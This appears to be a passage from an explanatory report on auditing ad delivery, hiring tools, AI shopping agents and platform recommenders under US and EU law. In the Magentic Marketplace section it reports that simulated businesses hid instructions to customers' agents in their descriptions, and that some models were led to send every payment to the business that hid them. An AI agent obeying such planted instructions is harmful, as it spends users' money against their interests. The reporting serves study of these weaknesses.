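where e₁ is the first group's share of the eligible audience's ad views and d₁ is its share of this ad's views. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent but the ad's views split 40 to 60, the variance is 10 percent, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

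Meta calculates this variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular viewers to make the two audiences more similar.

The settlement doesn't require every ad to meet a limit. It sets targets for coverage, the share of ads whose variance stays below a threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that checks Meta's reports, gives these figures for May to August 2024:

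| Ads with more than 1,000 views | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the larger set of ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and got exactly the same results, but it used totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. It also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data. Neither check could show whether Meta had counted the views correctly.

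Coverage also doesn't show which group loses. Suppose Black users have an eligible share of 20 percent but get 15.5 percent of every housing ad's views, with the difference going to white users. The variance is 4.5 percent, so every ad meets even the stricter threshold, although Black users see 22.5 percent fewer housing ads than they would in proportion to their share. A regulator who cares about access to housing overall would need to add up the shortfalls across ads and track which group each one affects.

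### What the external evaluation found

Imana and colleagues also point out that the settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. They also note that it gives a small ad the same weight as a large one. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent had 79 percent of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.

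To test the system, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. The researchers spent $20 on each ad.

In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10 percent without the system and always below 10 percent with it. For sex, variance was already below 5 percent without the system in 15 of 18 pairs. As outsiders, the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The test therefore shows that the system makes different ads reach similar audiences, but not that those audiences match the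 eligible one.

On average, ads run with the correction system reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per thousand people reached. For the hair product ad, which was normally shown mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of viewers in both groups in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

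These are direct effects on single ads. When one ad loses an auction, another takes its place, possibly another housing ad, so the total effect on how many people see housing ads could be smaller than 9.8 percent. The effect on prices could be larger, because all the other housing ads already had the system on and may have been bidding against each other for the same under-served viewers.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing $20 equally among four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the result with a single $20 campaign using Meta's system. In most of the 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Advertisers usually don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

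Meta has voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, but it seems to work less well there. The hair product's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without any label, 55 to 60 percent with a job or credit label, and 43 to 44 percent with the housing label. This comparison used only one product and three audiences, so it's a reason for more testing rather than a firm result.

### After June 2026

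The Justice Department told the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026, and neither side appears to have announced an extension. The department's web page about the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, dates from January 2025 and lists five compliance reports, the last of which covers the summer of 2024.

ConductAtlas, an automated monitor of companies' terms, recorded in July 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to label housing, job and financial ads. The label also restricts targeting, so the requirement doesn't show that Meta still runs the variance reduction system. An outsider could find out by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost $1,440 at $20 an ad.

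### When average scores mislead

Employers also use software to score or rank applicants. Auditors often test a scoring model by comparing the average scores of two groups. But a shortlist depends on who scores highest, and two groups with the same average can have different shares of top scorers.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested this with ten language models. The models read CVs for four jobs, and the name on each CV suggested one of eight combinations of sex and ethnicity. A CV's score was the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the candidate was a good fit. The researchers then drew one candidate from each group, shortlisted the highest scorers, and repeated this 1,800 times to see how often each group was selected.

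The gap in average scores barely predicted the gap in selection rates, with a correlation of only 0.13. It stayed below 0.2 as the shortlist grew from one place to five. An index based on rank, called the rank-biserial correlation, did much better, at 0.86. To calculate it, the auditor pairs every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B:

Index = share of pairs in which A ranks higher − share of pairs in which B ranks higher

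The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to rank higher. Suppose group A's scores are .92, .91, .90 and .27, and group B's are .78, .76, .74 and .72. Both groups average .75, so the usual test finds no gap, but a shortlist of three would contain only members of group A. Each of those three ranks above all four members of group B, and the last member of group A ranks below all four. Group A therefore ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and group B in the other 4, so the index is 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5.

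The CV scores in the study contained many extreme values like the .27 in this example. When the same models graded essays, their scores were more evenly distributed, and the average gap did nearly as well as the index (0.89 against 0.94). An auditor can't assume a measure that works for one task will work for another.

The choice of measure could also lead an employer to buy the wrong model. Cyberey and colleagues ordered the ten models from least to most biased. Ordering them by the average gap often put models with large selection gaps among the fairest, while using the rank index came much closer to the true order.

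The index's high correlation is less impressive than it looks, since the index and the shortlist both come from the order of the same scores. The index can also miss a gap at the top of the list because it gives every part equal weight. If eight candidates rank A, A, B, B, B, B, A, A, each group ranks higher in half of the pairs that compare an A with a B, so the index is zero, but a shortlist of two contains only As. An auditor who knows the shortlist's length can count the people from each group on it. The index is more useful when the length isn't known, but it's still safer to report selection gaps for several lengths as well.

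### New York's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred some employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit in the past year, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains. These employers must also publish the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

The details are in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection department. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Then

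Impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

If 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. A low ratio doesn't prove the tool is biased, because the calculation, unlike the paired job ads, doesn't adjust for differences in qualifications.

The median is also an odd measure to use if a recruiter reads only the top of the list. Suppose a tool ranks 100 men and 100 women, and the top 20 are all men, while the next 80 are 30 men and 50 women, spread evenly. Half of each group is in the top 100, but a recruiter who reads only the first 20 names sees no women.

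| How far the recruiter reads | Men read | Women read | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| First 60 | 35 | 25 | 0.71 |
| First 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The published impact ratio would be 1, but a recruiter who stopped after 20 names would see no women. Reporting the ratio at several depths would reveal the problem, as would an exposure measure that gives higher positions more weight.

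Whether the law covers this tool may depend on how the recruiter uses it. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the law as applying to output that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer who treats the ranking as one factor among several might decide that the tool doesn't need an audit.

Pooling applicants for different jobs can distort the ratio further. Suppose 40 women and 20 men apply for an office job, and 20 women and 40 men apply for a warehouse job. The tool gives every office applicant a higher score than every warehouse applicant, but within each job it ranks all the men above all the women. The median score falls between the two groups of applicants, so 40 of the 60 women score above it but only 20 of the 60 men do. The men's impact ratio is 0.5, which makes the tool look biased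 against men, even though it ranks them above the women for both jobs.

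## How can AI agents that choose for people be audited?

An AI agent that shops for someone may make the final choice itself, whereas a recruiter with a ranked list still decides whom to interview. Suppose a million people ask the same agent for a stapler, and eight brands would all do the job. If the agent picks the same brand every time, each purchase is easy to defend because the buyer gets a decent stapler, but the other seven brands sell nothing to those million people. The agent is in effect a ranking system whose list has one place, and an item's exposure is how often the agent picks it across all requests.

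### How widely do people use them?

Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its users, in September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can also make purchases. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI opened Dots, previously limited to people paying $100 a month, to $20 subscribers.

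Agents still place very few orders. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts their share at about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders. That figure is probably rough, because many agents buy through a shop's ordinary web pages and can be hard to recognise. But agent orders are growing fast. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, reports on its data page *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that its merchants received 197 times as many agent orders in the five days from Thanksgiving as in the 2025 peak season.

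Many more people ask an AI what to buy and then pay for it themselves than let an agent buy it for them. According to Manic, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose. For sellers, an assistant that recommends the same stapler to everybody has much the same effect as an agent that buys it.

### A shop where everything is random

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what drives an agent's choices. Each page showed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent got a picture of the page and an instruction to buy whatever would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which products had labels such as "Sponsored".

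They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product j has a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(b). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.897, which multiplies the odds by 6.7. A product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its odds to 6.7 to 9, a chance of 42.6 percent. The table gives the new chance for several such changes, each starting from 10 percent.

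| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Cut price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

By these estimates, a seller who moved up to the top row could raise the price by 113 percent with Claude, 91 percent with GPT-4.1 or 17 percent with Gemini and still sell as much. The two larger figures rely on extrapolation, since only about 1 percent of the experiment's random price changes were big enough to double a price.

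The effect of column also differed between models. If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would get 12.5 percent of the choices. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Claude and 13 percent for Gemini. Claude would most often pick the one second from the left in the top row, 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for Gemini. An auditor therefore can't use one attention curve for all agents, as many exposure studies do for people.

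Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect. Replacing the page with a plain text list didn't either, so the cause isn't just how the models read images.

Each row of the table shows only a direct effect, since the chances wouldn't change if every product on the page got the same label. The formula also assumes that when a product gains sales, it takes them from its rivals in proportion to what they had. That may be wrong for close substitutes, such as two watches from the same brand.

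Some mistakes were easier to identify. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7 percent of the time. Models also missed small price advantages, though newer models did so less often.

### Upgrades and rewritten descriptions

In a separate test, the researchers shuffled only the listings' positions. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it about 25 percent of the time. The Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers never sold.

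These shares can change suddenly. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products hadn't changed, but another Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top one. The official release's preference for the top row then grew between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same.

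All three of these models are from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the agents people use now. Forlini reports that Dots send different tasks to different models, recently including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. An audit of Dots would have to cover the whole mix of models and be repeated whenever OpenAI changed it. Allouah and colleagues have published their code and data, so repeating the experiment on newer models should be fairly easy.

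Sellers can adapt as well. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's description, using only its true features, and reran the same 200 shuffled pages. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Because the agent always bought one of the eight products, the other seven lost the same amount of share between them.

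### When sellers have agents too

Real sellers may also use agents, which can answer questions and make offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for, say, a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has outdoor seating. It messages some of the businesses it finds, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. The customer's gain is

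U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any.

Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. This doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equally good, but a business with a slightly slower computer could lose nearly every sale. Bansal and colleagues expect sellers to compete on speed instead of quality or price. An auditor could randomise the order and the prices together to find out how much better a late offer has to be to win, which these acceptance rates don't show.

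There is some evidence that customers lose too. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

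Position in the search results hardly mattered to the stronger models. GPT-4.1 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, although it strongly favoured the top left of Allouah and colleagues' page. This is possibly because agents in this market used the search results only to decide whom to contact, then chose a seller based on the offers. An audit that tests only the results page could therefore miss the stage where a business gains its advantage.

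Some businesses in the simulation also tried to cheat, for example by hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but with GPT-4o and some smaller models, the hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the business that hid them.

The businesses and customers were artificial, and none of them learned from earlier sales. In a real market, businesses that noticed the advantage of speed would respond faster, and the simulation can't show what the eventual outcome would be.

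### Rejected everywhere

If many people or companies rely on the same model, their choices become correlated. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. It matters most to whoever the model ranks low, because trying elsewhere no longer helps.

Suppose five employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If they judge independently and all applicants are equally strong, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 40 percent.

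| How the five employers choose | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, applicants equally strong | 40% | 1% |
| Independently, half of applicants strong and half weak | 40% | 8% |
| All with the same model | 40% | 40% |

Auditors who examine only one employer would find the same 40 percent in every row. They have to follow the same applicants across employers to see the difference.

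In the middle row, each employer rejects 10 percent of strong applicants and 70 percent of weak ones. Weak applicants are often rejected by every employer even though no employers share a model. An auditor who compared the observed rate with 1 percent would blame monoculture for all the excess, when some of it comes from differences between applicants.

The same problem affects evidence from real systems. Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found that different deployed systems tended to get the same cases right or wrong, and that improving the systems mostly didn't change this. For medical images, the overlap was partly, but not entirely, explained by cases that dermatologists also got wrong. Shared training data or components could explain some of the rest. The study is good evidence that using different suppliers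 doesn't guarantee independent judgements, but it doesn't show how often shopping agents reject the same sellers.

Monoculture can also hurt the people doing the choosing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. Suppose two employers, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. An employer judging alone ranks her first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 25 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 56 percent of the time, second 24 percent and third 20 percent.

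If both employers judge for themselves, one of them hires her 81 percent of the time, because the second employer makes a fresh judgement and may correct the first one's mistake. If both use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, and she is among them 80 percent of the time. Yet each employer is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does. The employer's chance rises from 41 to 45 percent if the other judges for itself, and from 39 to 40 percent if the other uses the algorithm.

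The overall loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. This result is more reassuring about how well jobs get filled than about how applicants fare, because a market can fill every job well while every employer rejects the same people.

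### What can outsiders measure?

Many of the methods for feeds and search also work on agents. An auditor can randomise the positions of an agent's options, as the Powermeter experiment did with Google's results. The auditor can also run the agent thousands of times without volunteers. Twin accounts work as they do for search engines. Agents that remember their users need accounts with a history, like the puppets trained on TikTok. To study correlated rejection, the auditor can put one set of CVs or product listings through several systems and count how many each rejects and how many they all reject.

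It is much harder to work out what happens to a seller in the real market. Seller i's share of the purchases that agents make is

Shareᵢ = w₁sᵢ₁ + w₂sᵢ₂ + …

where w₁ is the first model's share of those purchases and sᵢ₁ is how often that model picks seller i. Take the Fitbit that Claude chose 45 percent of the time and the other two models 25 percent. If Claude made a tenth of all purchases, the watch's overall share would be 27 percent. If Claude made four-fifths of them, it would be 41 percent.

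An auditor can use a mock shop to estimate how often each model picks a seller, but only for the requests and pages the auditor invents. Outsiders rarely know what real shoppers ask for, what the agent saw before choosing, or which model handled the request. They also don't know what share of purchases each model makes. Forter publishes a partial substitute, each agent's share of the orders that agents place with Forter's merchants. In the week of Black Friday, Muse placed 53 percent of these orders, Grok 19 percent and ChatGPT 18 percent. But the figures are by agent, not by underlying model, and they don't show which sellers got the orders.

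Sellers could fill part of this gap by pooling their records. Most product listings stay the same on the day a developer replaces a model, so a sudden shift in agent orders from some sellers to others would suggest that the new model caused it. The sellers would need to know the exact date of the change, rule out other causes, such as a sale that began the same day, and recognise which orders came from agents. On Forter's network, 80 percent of agent orders that week went through the shops' ordinary pages, where the agent fills in the forms much as a customer would.

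## What access do auditors have?

Platforms and AI developers already hold the data that sellers would reconstruct by pooling their order records. Most outside auditors lack this data, and the questions they can answer depend largely on who helps them.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they still can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only what any user has | Run fake accounts, buy paired ads, test an AI agent in a mock shop | How many real people have the same experience |
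| Help from users | Record or reorder volunteers' feeds, pay people to change a setting | How creators and sellers would respond to a change for everyone |
| Platform data | Add up an item's exposure over all its viewers, study the platform's past experiments | The effects of a ranking the platform has never tried |
| Control of the system | Show one user another's recommendations, split ad budgets, change a whole market's ranking | Effects that take longer than the experiment |

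Courts and regulators can sometimes order a company to grant the kinds of access in the lower rows of the table. For instance, Meta's settlement over housing ads required it to change how it delivers ads and to let an outside firm check its figures. Two EU laws now go further.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists social networks, shops and a booking site among these services. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT's duties start four months after designation, around the end of the year.

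Four articles matter most for auditing:

- Article 34 requires a company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it launches a feature likely to affect them critically. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. The company has to consider how its recommender contributes.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
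- Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The company publishes the report but may remove confidential parts.
- Article 40 requires the company to explain its algorithms to regulators and give researchers data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), researchers can also request non-public data through a national regulator, and a supplementary law known as the delegated act sets out the procedure.

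A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### TikTok's assessment of its own feed

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the risk assessment that TikTok published in 2025, which is the company's own Article 34 report, not an audit. In it, TikTok accepts that a run of videos on one theme can harm people even if every video follows the rules. TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending many similar videos in a row, but the report doesn't specify how many are too many.

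TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so removals don't show whether someone gets a fifth sad video in a row. The rating also covers long hours on the app and social comparison, which makes it even harder to tell how risky TikTok thinks its recommender is.

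A more useful figure would be how often a topic recurs after an account watches one video about it, such as the number of videos about loneliness among the next 200. Outsiders can measure this with fake accounts, much as Kaplan and colleagues did for cooking videos. TikTok could also compare the figure with and without dispersion, which outsiders can't switch off.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness or body image. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced this risk properly. TikTok can still contest the finding. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged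 the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against the company, none of which has had far-reaching consequences so far.

### Do mandated audits help?

An Article 37 auditor could catch a gap like the one Isola describes, but critics fear that such audits will instead make weak assessments look sound. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The law also sets no limit on, for example, how repetitive a feed may be, so the auditor may end up checking the company against its own standard. In its report, TikTok says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". An auditor could confirm that this happens without learning what users see.

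Defenders reply that auditors can make a vague duty testable by starting from a risk scenario, which specifies a type of user, a possible harm and the feature that might cause it. The scenario could be a 14-year-old who watches three videos about dieting, and the test could count how many of the next 200 are about weight. Defenders also argue that even a rough measure can show whether things are improving if auditors repeat it the same way every year.

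A recent case gives the second argument some support. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticised Meta's handling of scam ads, noting that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta wrote those assessments itself, but a series of audits would allow the same comparison, unless the company or its auditor kept changing the definitions.

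The critics seem right about audits that consist of reading documents and interviewing managers. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that nobody can declare a recommender compliant on that basis, because it keeps adapting and its behavior has to be tested. The defenders' case depends on auditors running such tests and publishing the numbers.

### When the law defines the problem narrowly

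Even a good test can miss the harm if it follows the law's definitions too closely. KInIT's audit of ads shown to minors on TikTok, which Solarova and colleagues discuss in their paper, is an example. The researchers used three pairs of minor and adult accounts to collect 7,095 videos over ten days, and their software classed 1,346 of these as advertising of some kind.

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans ads based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor. But the DSA counts something as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a shoe company pays an influencer instead, the ban doesn't apply, whether or not the influencer discloses the deal.

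TikTok passed this narrow test, but the influencer and brand promotions it showed minors matched their interests five to eight times as strongly as the formal ads it showed adults matched theirs. Those multiples are imprecise because they come from only three pairs of accounts, but an auditor who checked only the formal ads would have missed the profiling.

Solarova and colleagues want the EU to widen the definition and extend the ban to match. Another EU law already prohibits hidden advertising, but it doesn't require platforms to look for promotions that their recommenders target at children.

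### What the research interfaces return

Researchers who want public data under Article 40(12) mostly have to use an interface that the platform provides. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of what users see is available through these interfaces. They ran one fake account on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok's For You feed around the German election of February 2025. They used software to record every post as the platform delivered it, more than 4,000 in all, and then looked for the same posts through the official interfaces.

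| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available to researchers | about 75% | about 50% |
| Data fields available for each post | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram figure for posts is out of date because it reflects an old rule that gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the cutoff to 1,000 and then to 100, and 97.5 percent of the posts in the sample would meet the current cutoff. The old rule excluded nearly half of the posts Instagram recommended, so follower count was a poor guide to which posts mattered.

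On TikTok, most of the missing posts may have disappeared from the platform. Only 77 percent of the videos were still online by 4 March 2025, and the researchers queried the interface between March and June. This is still a serious problem for auditors, because the videos that disappear aren't a random sample. Only 54 percent of the political videos were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. The software looked for content about only one party, the far-right AfD, so the gap may not apply to politics in general. Many of the lost videos had been viewed more than 100,000 times. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available.

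The figures for data fields are rougher. The TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison in 2023 and the Instagram figure from a single post, and both count trivial fields equally with important ones. But some of the missing Instagram fields have names suggesting that they record whether the platform limited a post's distribution or made it harder to share. An auditor would need that information to tell whether a safeguard was working.

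Quotas limit what researchers can do with the rest. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. Each fake account saw 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour of browsing, so at one query per post, a week's quota would cover three to five days of one person's feed. The interfaces let researchers look up posts but not the feeds in which people saw them, so researchers can't use the interfaces by themselves to tell which users a ranking favours or how high it places an item.

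### Non-public data and the platforms' objections

Article 40(4) could fill some of these gaps. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, researchers had asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, but regulators had not approved any request under Article 40(4). Applicants must work at an academic institution, study a systemic risk, show that they can't get the data elsewhere and apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

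Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only predefined, aggregated datasets.

Platforms object that wider access would threaten privacy, security and trade secrets. The privacy argument is strong, because a record of what someone watched can reveal an illness or their politics even without a name attached. Details of a ranking can also help spammers. Article 40(5) therefore lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a request if complying would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information, but the platform must suggest another way to supply suitable data.

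These objections are weaker for much of the data that Bekavac and Mayer found missing, because TikTok and Instagram already send it to the browser of anyone who views the post. Weller also pointed out that platforms regularly sell data that they call too sensitive to share with researchers. Researchers can study truly private records inside a secure system that the platform or a third party runs. But if the platform also approves their code and reviews their results, it gains some control over its own audit.

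Weller recommended combining official, scraped and user-donated data. A platform might treat suspected test accounts differently from ordinary ones, so it helps to compare several sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

### A direct ban on self-preferencing

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates ranking more directly. Article 6(5) bars a "gatekeeper", a large company that the Commission has designated, from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others. The Commission had to show harm to competition in the Google Shopping case, but it doesn't have to under Article 6(5).

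In July 2026, the European Commission decided that Google Search had broken this rule. Its *Case DMA.100193* (2026) covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Google had said in its compliance reports that its changes to the search page were enough. The Commission fined Google €890 million, of which €460 million was for self-preferencing and the rest for restrictions on app developers, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). It gave Google 60 days to end both practices. The search case took 28 months from its formal opening, even though the Commission did not have to prove harm.

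Fines under the DSA have mainly concerned matters other than access. The largest reported by July 2026 was €550 million for AliExpress over illegal and unsafe products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Temu, another online marketplace, was fined €200 million and must now examine whether its recommender spreads illegal goods and use "reliable metrics" to check its remedies (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). X's €120 million fine was partly for failing to give researchers enough access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave it six months to comply (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

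### Fake accounts, scraping and the law

Researchers who collect data without permission mainly risk breaking a contract. TikTok's research terms limit researchers to its official tools and forbid scraping, and Meta's terms also prohibit automated collection outside its own tool. Both companies restrict combining research data with other data. A company could respond to a breach by closing the researcher's accounts, withdrawing official access or suing.

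Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their study conflicts with these terms. They had to collect posts independently and match them with the official data, since nobody can check whether an interface is complete by using only that interface. They argue that the public interest justified this. To limit the intrusion, they collected only what the feeds delivered in ordinary use and published only aggregate results. Their defence seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

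In the United States, auditors face less risk of criminal liability than they did in 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues described their five designs. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge concluded that their plan to create fake accounts in breach of websites' terms would not be a crime under that law. The ruling doesn't prevent a platform from suing for breach of contract.

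EU law gives researchers a right to public data, but it is unclear whether they may scrape it. Bekavac and Mayer want the DSA to permit scraping explicitly, perhaps with registered accounts or approved internet addresses as a safeguard. The Commission is considering whether to recognise scraping as a legitimate form of access. Data protection law would still apply, because posts contain personal data even if the account used to collect them is fake. According to Peers, the courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaking the DSA. If a platform refuses access, a researcher may therefore have to wait for a regulator to act.
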